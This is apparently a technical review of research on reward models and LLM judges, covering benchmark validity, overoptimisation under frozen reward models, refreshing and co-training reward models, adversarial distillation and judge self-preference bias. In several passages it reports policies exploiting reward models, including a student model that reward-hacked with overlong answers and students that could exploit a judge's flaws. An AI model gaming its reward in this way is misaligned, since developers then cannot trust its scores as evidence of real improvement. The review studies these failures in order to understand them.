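*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark for reward models and checked how well its scores predict results in practice. For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones.

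They first tried best-of-N selection. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, wrote 16 responses to each prompt in tests that included mathematics, coding and factual questions. When 113 reward models chose among these responses, the quality of their choices correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' benchmark scores. Best-of-N depends only on which response scores highest, so the distances between scores don't matter. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N.

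Malik and colleagues then trained the same language model with 17 of the reward models, using the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO. The language model started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tests. For comparison, direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler method that needs no separate reward model, raised its average to 60.3. Most reward models with benchmark scores between about 50 and 68 did roughly as well as DPO, and the best did better. Within this range, a higher benchmark score made little difference.

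The exceptions were reward models that didn't match the policy. Some of the highest scorers on the benchmark often failed to help because they started from a different model than the policy did. Reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did badly at training Tulu 3 8B SFT, even though the two models share a base model and differ only in their later training. Results also dropped, though less sharply, when a reward model had learned from different prompts than those used in PPO. Weakening the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point didn't remove the gap.

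Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to reuse a good reward model's recipe, including its preference data and training settings, rather than its saved weights. In their experiments, for example, combining two preference datasets gave better average benchmark scores than either dataset alone, whichever model they started from. A developer can apply such a recipe to a reward model that starts from the same model as the policy. This takes another training run but no new human judgements.

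The advice is sensible, but the evidence for the effect of lineage is narrow. Every PPO run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, and all the reward models used its tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model processes, because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement. The runs don't show whether Llama Instruct would learn better from reward models of its own lineage, or whether the Tulu-based ones are better for PPO whatever the starting model. They also don't separate the effect of low reward variance from the effect of errors on unfamiliar responses. A shared lineage isn't always necessary, since GRM-Gemma-2-2B worked well for Pythia-1B, which belongs to an unrelated family.

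An earlier experiment found accuracy to be a better guide. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used nine reward models to train copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and collected 12,190 votes from people comparing the results. The reward models' accuracy on human preferences predicted these votes best, with a correlation of 0.77, while scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with them.

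The training method probably explains part of the difference. Frick and colleagues used DPO, which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other. Each reward model ranked 16 responses to every prompt, and the researchers formed pairs from the ranking, so the distances between scores had no effect. They caution that they tested only one base model and that other algorithms may need different qualities in a reward model.

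### Implicit reward models

A language model trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model, called an implicit reward model. Its score for a response is $\beta \ln\bigl(\pi_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the language model before training and $\beta$ is a constant, so anyone who reuses the score needs both models. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that such scores depend heavily on exact wording. In one test, the good responses agreed with a statement and the bad ones disagreed. Implicit reward models ranked the original responses perfectly but got only about 2% of paraphrased pairs right, while ordinary reward models trained on the same data got them all right. This is a serious weakness for reuse, because a new language model will word its responses differently.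 Implicit reward models also give responses scores that are closer together, which would tend to slow reinforcement learning. But after training on general conversation, they ranked 72% of mathematics and coding pairs correctly, compared with 62% for ordinary reward models.

### Errors that help and errors that harm

A wrong score can speed up training, slow it down or make no difference. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect depends largely on the product given earlier, which is a response's probability multiplied by the distance between its score and the policy's average.

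Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all the others have −1. The policy writes the best response 1% of the time and the mediocre one 30%, so its average reward is −0.44. The table compares training on the true reward with training on a reward that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1:

| Response | Upward push with the true reward | Upward push with the wrong reward |
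|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 | 0.01 × 1.98 = 0.020 |
| Mediocre | 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372 | 0.30 × (−0.02) = −0.006 |

With the true reward, the push towards the mediocre response is about 26 times as strong. The policy soon writes little else, and the best response becomes even rarer. By then the average reward is close to 0.8 and the variance close to zero, so progress almost stops. With the wrong reward, only the best response scores above average, and the policy moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay under the true reward can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start.

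The wrong reward also has a much lower starting variance, 0.04 against 0.70, yet training on it reaches the best response sooner. This is consistent with the −1/3 bound, which sets only a minimum time. A high starting variance doesn't guarantee fast learning, because the variance can collapse during training.

The most familiar harmful error is a high score for a bad response, which leads to reward hacking. Training can also stall at a bad response, as it does at the mediocre one, if the policy writes it often and its inflated score is between the policy's average and the best response's score. A wrong score has almost no effect if the policy hardly ever writes the response, and it is generally harmless if it is below the policy's average, unless the response is actually the best one.

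The effect of a reward model's error can therefore change when the learner does. If the reward model wrongly gives a bad response a reward of 0.8, the error is harmless to a policy that writes that response once in a million attempts, but it can stall the training of a policy that writes it 30% of the time. The original policy also changes as it trains, and the reward model may become less accurate on the policy's later responses, a problem the next section covers.

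The same reasoning applies to rewards that programmers write by hand. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb and meeting a second requirement. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, half points could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When it initially followed the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work. In some exceptions, half points taught the model both instructions and the all-or-nothing reward failed. A model that almost never follows both instructions gets nearly the same all-or-nothing score every time, so it has little to learn from.

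Shang and colleagues also used their theory, which they proved for a single prompt and a simple kind of policy, to design a "harm-aware" measure of a reward model's accuracy. This measure does not count a wrong ranking as an error if all the worse responses score below the policy's average. Calculating that average requires sampling responses from the policy, so the same reward model can have a different accuracy for each learner.

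The researchers tested harm-aware accuracy by training four language models with 13 reward models each. It usually predicted the true improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. Both measures were considerably less predictive when calculated on RewardBench 2 than on the language models' training prompts.

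## Freezing, refreshing or co-training a language model's reward model

A reward model that works for a policy at the start of training can stop working later, because the policy's responses change as it learns. Developers can freeze the reward model and stop training the policy before the reward model fails, refresh it occasionally with new comparisons, or co-train it by updating it alongside the policy throughout the run. The choice affects how good the policy becomes and what they can reuse afterwards.

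### How long a frozen reward model lasts

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how training a language model on a frozen reward model goes wrong. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then trained language models to score well on the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the language models' responses.

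The learned score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. The researchers plotted both against the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over the trained policy's responses, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response has become. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score in reinforcement learning was roughly

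$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

with the starting policy at 0. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.4. The gold score then peaks at about 1.8 when the KL divergence is 20, drops to 0.8 at 100 and is back to 0 at about 150. By that point the policy is no better than it was before training, although its learned score is higher than ever.

Larger reward models had a lower $\beta$, while $\alpha$ barely changed. In the example, lowering $\beta$ to 0.3 raises the peak to 3.1 and delays it until the KL divergence reaches about 106. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit formula for the effect of data, and that the same rise and fall occurs when developers train on preferences without a reward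 model.

One result from Gao and colleagues is mildly encouraging for reuse, because a larger policy did not exploit the reward model any faster than a smaller one. The two policies, with 6 billion and 1.2 billion parameters, reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between learned and gold scores was about the same. The larger policy gained less, but it had started out better. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and both policies came from the GPT-3 family.

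Developers often add a penalty that grows with the policy's KL divergence from its starting point to keep the policy close to it. In these experiments, the penalty made the policy stop moving sooner but did not improve the gold score at any given distance, so it worked much like ending the run early. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

Collecting more comparisons before training starts would not solve the whole problem. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model is usually too simple to match human preferences everywhere, so training finds the best match for the responses in its data. A straight line fitted to one stretch of a curve has the wrong slope for another stretch, however many points it was fitted to. Similarly, the best reward model for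 the starting policy's responses is generally not the best one for the responses the policy writes later.

A frozen reward model may still be good enough for a short run. In *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), a language model learned to propose machine-learning ideas, and its only reward came from a frozen critic that predicted whether each idea would be an improvement. The critic made 16 predictions per idea, and the majority result set the reward. Over runs of about 40 steps, this gave the model a useful signal even though nobody ran the experiments.

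### Collecting new comparisons between rounds

Refreshing repeats the original procedure with the newest policy. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) noticed that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, and suspected that the data contained too few good responses. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and policy. Because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, they showed the crowdworkers responses from several saved versions of the policy at once.

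A controlled experiment tested whether the new comparisons helped simply by adding data. One reward model was trained on about 44,000 of the original comparisons. Another was trained on the same number, split equally among comparisons from the original models, from a stage in which an earlier reward model picked the best of several responses, and from refreshed policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the second reward model, so the source of the comparisons mattered as well as their number.

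Even the refreshed reward model ranked good responses less accurately than mediocre ones. Its accuracy was 74% on comparisons from the original models, 70% on those from the best-of-several stage and 67% on those from refreshed policies. As a policy improves, the differences between its responses become subtler, so ranking them gets harder with each round.

Bai and colleagues also reused their reward models with other learners, with some success. Almost all of the comparisons contained responses from 52-billion-parameter models, yet policies more than fifty times smaller improved when trained on the resulting rewards. The smaller policies were less stable, probably because their responses were unlike any in the comparisons.

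Meta regularly refreshed the reward model for its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the company collected more than a million human comparisons in weekly batches, and gathered new ones with the latest chat models before each round of tuning. The paper warns that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly without fresh comparisons. Meta also kept public comparisons of other models' responses in the training data. It saw no harm from them and thought they might make the reward model harder to exploit.

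The policy can also forget things between rounds. In the early rounds, Meta trained each version only on the best-scoring responses from the previous version, and the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best responses from all earlier versions fixed this, though the paper gives no figures. Those old responses trained the policy directly, whereas old comparisons affect it only through the reward model.

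### How much refreshing helps

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of refreshing. If a policy travels a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, its final gold score should be $\beta d \ln k$ higher than if it had travelled the same distance on one reward model. In the example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, a policy that travels a distance of 10 ends with a gold score of 0.8 on one reward model and 6.3 on four, because it stays on the steep early part of the curve in each stage. The prediction assumes that every refresh works as well as the first and that the distances add up.

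In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested refreshing the reward model over four rounds. They trained a policy with 410 million parameters, used a gold reward model in place of people, and collected comparisons for 1,000 prompts in each round. The gold score rose by less over time and had largely levelled off after three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method they tried.

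The best method kept the comparisons from every round and restarted the policy from its original fine-tuned version each time. After a single round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies restarted in this way still had positive gold scores at that divergence.

Restarting worked better than continuing because an overoptimised policy was hard to repair. When each round began from the previous round's policy, the policy never recovered from the damage done in the second round. Its responses had also become less varied, so reinforcement learning had a narrower range to learn from. Starting partway between the old policy and the new one gave steady progress but couldn't repair the worst runs. A policy can therefore carry an old reward model's errors into a new round even after developers have discarded that reward model.

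Keeping old comparisons helped mainly by providing more data. When Wolf and colleagues drew a fixed number of comparisons from all rounds, the result was only slightly better than with the newest round alone. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did not beat using the latest one when the models were small, but with larger models it came close to the best method by the fourth round.

The runs that used only the newest comparisons also provide evidence about reuse. Their reward models learned from a trained policy's responses and were then used to train a restarted policy. New agents failed in the similar HalfCheetah experiment, but here the restarted policies did much better than in the first round. This is probably because a fine-tuned language model already writes sensible responses, so it has less to learn than a simulated robot that starts with random movements.

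### Reweighting old comparisons

New human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the policy has become more likely to write. To get a pair's weight, they divide each response's new probability by its old one and multiply the two ratios. If the policy has become three times as likely to write one response and half as likely to write the other, the pair's weight is 1.5.

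After each retraining, the method also measures the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one, because the reward model should now be accurate near the current policy. It resets the critic that predicts the policy's scores, because the critic learned to predict scores from the old reward model. Retraining too often made the results worse, apparently because the new critic had too little time to become accurate.

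With three stages, the method improved every policy tested. When summarising online posts, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, up from 62.9% with a frozen reward model. A chatbot version of the same model improved less, from 21.3% to 24.5%.

It is less clear that the reweighting caused the improvement. In a separate test with one random seed, the frozen reward model gave a win rate of 59.6%. Moving the reference point for the KL penalty, without changing the reward model, raised it to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. The weighting was also very mild. To stop a few pairs from dominating, the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001, so a pair that had become a million times more likely would count only about 1.4% more. Noticeably different weights would require far larger changes in probability.

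The method also requires the probability that the original policy would write each old response. A developer cannot calculate the weights for comparisons whose responses came from an unknown model, or from one that provides text without probabilities.

### Generative Adversarial Distillation

Co-training is most natural when the reward model is a discriminator, because a program can produce new training pairs for it without asking anyone to judge them. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used this approach to train small open models, the students, to imitate GPT-5-Chat, the teacher. OpenAI provides the teacher's text but not its probabilities, so the usual method is simply to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers. Their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), goes further:

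1. The researchers collect the teacher's answers to about 200,000 prompts from real chatbot users.
2. In a warm-up stage, the student trains on these answers. A discriminator, which starts as a copy of the student with a new output layer, learns to score the teacher's answer to each prompt above the student's.
3. The student then writes eight answers to each prompt, and the discriminator scores them.
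4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, GRPO, makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.
5. The discriminator trains on the same eight answers, each paired with the teacher's, using the Bradley-Terry penalty that reward models use for human preferences.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat for two passes through the prompts.

GPT-4o graded the results on a scale where 50 means as good as its own reference answers. A Qwen2.5 student with 14 billion parameters scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after ordinary fine-tuning and 52.1 after GAD, while the teacher scored 51.7. On prompts from other sources, ordinary fine-tuning sometimes made students worse, but GAD still improved them. Human graders also preferred GAD's answers in most comparisons.

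These gains may partly reflect longer answers. The 14-billion-parameter student's answers grew from 322 to 439 tokens on the main test, well past the teacher's 329, and language-model graders often favour longer answers. The researchers also used GPT-4o to choose which saved version of each student to report, although they excluded versions whose answers were too long.

The discriminator has to match its student's ability as well as keep up with its behaviour. When a student had warmed up but its discriminator had not, GAD did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. Pairing a 3-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered the student's score from 48.9 to 47.8. This resembles the case of the image generators that learned little from one large discriminator. It suggests that anyone moving to a larger student should probably build a new discriminator of the student's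 size.

### What the frozen-discriminator test isolates

Ye and colleagues compared GAD with a version that used a frozen discriminator. They warmed up a student as before, froze it, and trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes through the data. They then froze the discriminator and trained the student on its scores. After about 300 steps, the student was reward hacking, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. With GAD, the student remained stable for thousands of steps.

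The discriminator in this test had learned from the same student's answers, so a change of architecture or starting point cannot explain the failure. The student's own progress was enough to make the discriminator unreliable. A different student would presumably have had at least as much trouble.

The discriminator's formula suggests how the answers could have become so long. If a student's answers start out slightly shorter than the teacher's, a longer answer is more likely to be the teacher's. A frozen discriminator keeps rewarding length after the student has caught up, whereas an updated one would start to classify very long answers as the student's. The researchers did not test this explanation.

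The test changed both whether the discriminator kept learning and which student answers it learned from. The frozen discriminator had trained for two passes against an unchanging student, while GAD's had seen answers from a student that kept improving. Perhaps the frozen one failed because it had seen too little variety, or because it had trained for too long against an easy target. Schäfer and colleagues found that an image discriminator trained against a frozen generator became nearly perfect at classification but very easy to fool.

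A more direct test would be to freeze the discriminator at the end of a GAD run and train a new student on its scores. This would show whether the scores are reusable, which the existing test cannot do because its discriminator never trained alongside a changing student. The existing test also leaves out refreshing the discriminator every 100 or 200 steps. Since the frozen discriminator lasted for about 300 steps, occasional updates might have been enough.

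### Mixing old responses into the discriminator's data

A co-trained discriminator can forget the student's earlier mistakes, as image discriminators do. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by mixing in some of the student's earlier answers, much as a hall of fame reuses old opponents.

They first work out what score GAD's discriminator should give. Suppose it sees answers A and B to a prompt and must say which one the teacher wrote. The odds in favour of A are the probability that the teacher writes A and the student writes B, divided by the probability of the reverse. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of those odds. The best possible score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore

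$$r(x,y) = \ln\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{negatives}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to that prompt, and the negatives are the student's answers in the discriminator's training data. As with an image discriminator, the learner is part of the formula.

Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a teacher that writes A 80% of the time and B 20%, and a student that does the opposite. With only the student's current answers as negatives, the best discriminator scores A above B by $\ln 16$, or 2.77. If half of the negatives instead come from earlier versions of the student, which wrote A and B equally often, the negatives are 35% A and 65% B, and the gap shrinks to 2.01. The discriminator still scores A higher, but its scores respond less to the student's latest shift towards B.

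The smaller gap would not affect the student in this example, because GRPO rescales the scores within each group. The paper notes that old answers matter only when they change the order of the scores or their relative spacing, which requires at least three different answers.

Half of each discriminator update used comparisons from a pool of 4,096, drawn from about the last 16 training steps. The student trained only on fresh answers. In tests with a Qwen student and a Llama student, judged by three language models, average scores were 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points higher than with GAD, for the same amount of discriminator training. The new method scored higher than GAD in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set, although these are not independent tests. In one pair of runs, the discriminator's accuracy on fresh answers fell below chance six times with GAD and once with the new method.

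The pool keeps answers for only sixteen steps, and the formula gives a reason not to keep them much longer. Suppose the student in the example has learned to write A 80% of the time, like the teacher, but half of the negatives still come from old versions that wrote A and B equally often. The negatives are then 65% A, and the best discriminator still scores A above B by 0.77. Training against it would push the student past 80% A, and the gap would remain positive even if the student wrote only A. If the pool covers only recent steps, the old answers drop out and the gap closes.

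Whether to keep old samples therefore depends on what their labels mean. A person's preference remains valid after the policy changes, so Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping every comparison. A discriminator's labels record which model wrote each answer, and too many answers from earlier versions of the student misrepresent the current one. The teacher's answers, however, remain useful for any student. Ma and colleagues trained their own students on the teacher's answers that the GAD project had released, and built new discriminators for those students.

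### Tasks with known answers

Co-training can be safer when the correct answer doesn't depend on either model. *Cooper* (2025) updates a policy and its reward model in the same training step, and the reward model is given a reference answer along with the question and the policy's response. Whether a response agrees with the reference doesn't depend on which policy wrote it. The reward model may still need updates because a new policy can word its answers in unfamiliar ways. Those updates only need to correct the dependence on a particular policy that comes from the reward model's training data.

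*RL Tango* (2025) alternates between training one language model to solve problems with known answers and training another to check the solutions by writing a judgement of each step. The two models are meant to improve each other, whereas in GAD a perfect student would leave the discriminator unable to do better than chance. A checker that has become good at finding errors should therefore be more useful to a new model than a discriminator from a finished GAD run, although the checker may have learned most about the errors of the model it trained with.

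Many writing tasks have no answer to check against. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains a model to criticise another model's draft, and compares several ways to reward it. One reward considers the criticism alone, including whether it is specific and accurate. Another considers only whether the revised draft is better than the first. A combined score also checks whether the writer acted on the criticism. The last two depend on the writer by definition, since the same advice can score lower with a writer that can't follow it.

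### Written rubrics instead of a discriminator

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a response. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, replaced the discriminator with rubrics that a language model writes during training. For each prompt, the teacher writes 4 to 12 weighted criteria based on four of its own answers and eight of the student's. It then checks each of the student's answers against each criterion, without seeing its own answers. The reward for each answer is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

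In one example, a student had to show that an equation has no solution. The first answer gave a coherent argument but missed the key point, while the second invented a derivation and guessed a number. Under the rubric, they scored 0.77 and 0.23. A judge that gave each answer a single overall score scored them much closer, at 0.70 and 0.55.

The method worked far better than GAD on competition mathematics. A Qwen3 student with 4 billion parameters, trained with GPT-5.2-chat as its teacher, improved from 24.2% to 65.0% on the 2024 AIME competition, compared with 27.5% under GAD. But the rubrics explain only a small part of this difference, because two methods that used a language model's overall scores reached about 62%. Most of the gain seems to come from using a capable model to grade the student's work, whereas GAD's discriminator starts as a copy of the student and has to learn what separates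 good mathematics from bad by comparing examples. On tests of science, medical advice and following instructions, the methods differed by less than two points.

Each rubric depends partly on the current student. A criterion that all eight answers meet, or that none meets, gives the student nothing to learn from, so the teacher looks for criteria that address the student's current weaknesses. A saved rubric may therefore be uninformative for a stronger student, but it can still be correct, because whether an answer contains a particular step doesn't depend on which student wrote it. That makes an old rubric easier to reuse than an old discriminator, and a person can read the rubric first to see what it rewards.

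The disadvantage is that the teacher has to run throughout training to write criteria and check answers, while GAD needs only a stored set of the teacher's answers. The results also depend on the teacher's judgement, and a student could learn to exploit flaws in that judgement.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the model from before training as the judge, but adds the judging criteria one at a time. The newest criterion gets half of the total weight and the earlier ones share the other half equally, so when the fourth is added, it counts for 1/2 and each of the first three for 1/6. Keeping the old criteria prevents the policy from abandoning what it has already learned, and they don't go out of date as a student's old answers do.

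### Measuring progress with a moving score

A frozen reward model gives the same response the same score throughout a run, so scores from different points in the run are comparable, even though they may be wrong. Scores from a co-trained reward model are not comparable in this way. In the example of answers A and B, the gap between the two answers' scores falls from 2.77 to 0 as the student improves from giving A 20% of the time to 80%. The constant $c(x)$ can also change with every update, so a change in the student's average score doesn't by itself show whether the student has improved.

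The discriminator's accuracy is no better a guide, because it can fall to 50% either when the student has matched the teacher or when the discriminator has stopped working. In the runs that Ma and colleagues analysed most closely, accuracy averaged about 89% with GAD and 90% with their own method. They caution that such accuracy depends on both the student and the discriminator.

Developers therefore need a measure from outside the training loop. The GAD researchers used GPT-4o and human graders, and Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare saved versions of the policy. Because crowdworkers are slow and expensive, Bai and colleagues also tried splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They trained the policy on one reward model and used the other only to grade it. The two scores agreed at first and then diverged, which showed that the policy had begun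 to exploit the reward model it was training on. This check needs no further comparisons from crowdworkers, but two reward models built from the same kind of data can share a mistake, and both scores would then rise as the policy exploited it.

An outside measure stays independent only if developers use it sparingly. Choosing among a few dozen saved versions of the student by a judge's score slightly favors versions the judge overrates, and training on its scores would favor them much more. The judge that measures progress should also stay fixed for the whole run. If developers replace it partway through, they have to rescore the earlier versions with the new judge before comparing them with later ones.

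## Judges trained on one generation of models and used on the next

Keeping the same judge makes scores comparable over time, but the judge may become less accurate as the models it grades change.

### Testing old judges on new responses

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures how well fine-tuned judges handle responses from newer models. It uses weak language models to represent older ones and strong models to represent newer ones. On DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, the weak models were right 17% to 26% of the time and the strong ones 42% to 50%. The strong models were mostly newer, but all the models came out within about nine months of each other, so the experiment is more about ability than age.

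A judge gets a correct and an incorrect response to each question and has to pick the correct one. Both responses come from the same model, so the judge can't succeed by recognising a better model's style. The researchers trained three judges (Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B) on the weak models' responses, and separate copies on the strong models' responses to the same questions. GPT-4o supplied sample judgements with explanations. The three training recipes were imitation of the correct judgements, DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect judgements, and a combination of the two.

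A verdict counts as correct only if the judge picks the right response in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%. These are the results for Mistral-24B with DPO, on questions it had not trained on:

| Judge trained on | Accuracy on old (weak) responses | Accuracy on new (strong) responses |
|---|---|---|
| Old responses | 68.56% | 65.36% |
| New responses | 66.30% | 69.73% |

The paper defines four measures, each of which is a difference between two of these numbers:

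| Measure | What it compares | Result in points |
|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | The old judge on new responses and on old ones | 65.36 − 68.56 = −3.20 |
| RefreshAdvantage | The new judge and the old judge, both on new responses | 69.73 − 65.36 = 4.37 |
| BackCompatibility | The new judge and the old judge, both on old responses | 66.30 − 68.56 = −2.26 |
| CompatibilityShift | The new judge on old responses and on new ones | 66.30 − 69.73 = −3.43 |

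All nine old judges on DeepScaleR (three models, each trained with three recipes) did worse on new responses than on old ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training on new responses instead always raised accuracy on them, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The largest gain was for Ministral-8B with the combined recipe. The paper's text attributes it to Mistral-24B with DPO, but that judge's raw accuracies show a gain of 4.4 points. The new judges also handled old responses well, scoring between 3.3 points below and 2.1 points above the old judges.

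The researchers repeated the experiment with Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. The pattern was the same but weaker. The old judges lost at most 1.8 points on new responses, and retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points.

Updating an old judge should take less computation than training a new one, so Singh, Xu and colleagues also trained the old DPO judges further on new responses. This reduced the gap between each judge's accuracy on old and new responses from 5.5 points to 2.9 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.6 to 0.4 for Ministral-8B and from 3.2 to 0.8 for Mistral-24B.

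The paper concludes that retraining the last two judges from scratch after the update has almost no further benefit, but its raw accuracies contradict this. On new responses, Ministral-8B did not improve and Mistral-24B gained only 0.7 points. Their gaps closed mainly because they got worse on old responses. All three updated judges were still about four points less accurate on new responses than judges trained from scratch on those responses. The updates ran for about 1,000 training steps, compared with 2,800, so a longer update might have done better.

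Unfamiliar questions could hurt a judge's performance more than responses from unfamiliar models. When the responses came from the same group of models as in training, nearly all the judges did worse on questions they had not trained on, by as much as 10.2 points. A developer who refreshes a judge's training data should therefore add new questions as well as new responses.

### Are newer responses simply harder to judge?

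A judge trained on older models may be less accurate on newer models' responses because stronger models make subtler mistakes, which any judge would find harder to spot. Lower accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the judge is specific to the models it was trained on.

The study's own data suggest that greater difficulty could account for most of the drop. The researchers also tested the three base models as judges before any training, when they could not have adapted to either group's responses. These untrained judges lost 2.7 to 4.7 points on the new DeepScaleR responses, with an average of 3.5, compared with an average of 3.6 for the nine trained judges. The comparison is rough because two of the untrained judges were not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

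Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found the same effect more directly in *Variation in Verification* by having 15 general-purpose models solve problems with known answers and check one another's solutions. As the solvers got stronger, the checkers became much worse at rejecting wrong solutions and only slightly better at accepting right ones. A checker therefore helps weaker models more. When GPT-4o filtered out solutions it judged wrong, the gap in accuracy between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B shrank by about three quarters.

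The gain from retraining is better evidence of dependence on the old models, because both judges are tested on the same responses. Across the nine DeepScaleR judges, training on new responses instead of old ones raised accuracy on new responses by an average of 4.1 points and lowered it on old responses by an average of 1.1. If the new responses were simply better training material, accuracy should have risen on both. The change was more favourable on new responses than on old ones in all nine cases. With 2,500 pairs per test, some of the individual differences could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is convincing.

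These judges show only moderate dependence by data. A judge trained on a mixture of old and new responses, as Meta's reward models for Llama 2 were, might avoid most of it, but the study did not include one.

The study also measured only how accurately the judges graded finished responses, and did not use the judges to train a new model. Training would push a model toward responses that the judge overrates, as it did with the policies in earlier sections, so a loss of a few points in accuracy could matter more in training than in an evaluation.

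### Judges that favour their own responses

Judges that nobody has fine-tuned on a particular generation's responses can still be biased towards some models, starting with themselves.

This self-preference is difficult to measure because a strong model may choose its own response simply because it is better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared responses of similar quality. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 20 models' responses to 100 prompts, giving each a score out of 10. The paper treated two responses as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each of the 20 models then compared its own responses with equally good ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders.

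LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own response in both orders 74.1% of the time. When neither response was its own, it chose a given response in both orders 43.4% of the time. The difference, 0.307, is its self-preference score. Subtracting the second rate adjusts for position effects and general preferences, such as a preference for long answers. Eight models favoured their own responses, nine favoured other models' responses and three were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, −0.229.

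DeepSeek-V3-0324 was almost neutral on self-preference, with a score of 0.024, while its successor V3.2 scored 0.226. A developer who has checked one version of a judge therefore needs to check the next one too.

These scores depend on the two reference models correctly judging which responses are equal. If both underrate LongCat's responses, LongCat's preference for its own responses is partly justified. The reference models' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.66 with each other, but human experts agreed with the method about which pairs were equal in about 80% of deliberately difficult cases.

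Self-preference may also depend on what a judge can tell about a response's author. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared list, which removed differences in writing style. When the judges didn't know which model had picked each set, self-preference disappeared. When the sets were labelled, judges gave higher scores to those labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's, whether or not the labels were true. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) also found no clear self-preference in GPT-OSS-120b, whose scores for its own summaries were within 1.5 points of the other judges' scores. The candidate summaries were similar in length, and the test could have missed a small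 bias.

Hiding the authors' names is an easy precaution, though it can't hide a recognisable style. Yang, Hu and colleagues also reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in the models where it was large. They had the judge choose between the two responses separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority.

### Judges that share a model's mistakes

Using a different model as the judge doesn't remove the problem if that model makes the same mistakes. A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so if it mistakes a wrong answer for a correct one, it will give credit to every model that gives that answer.

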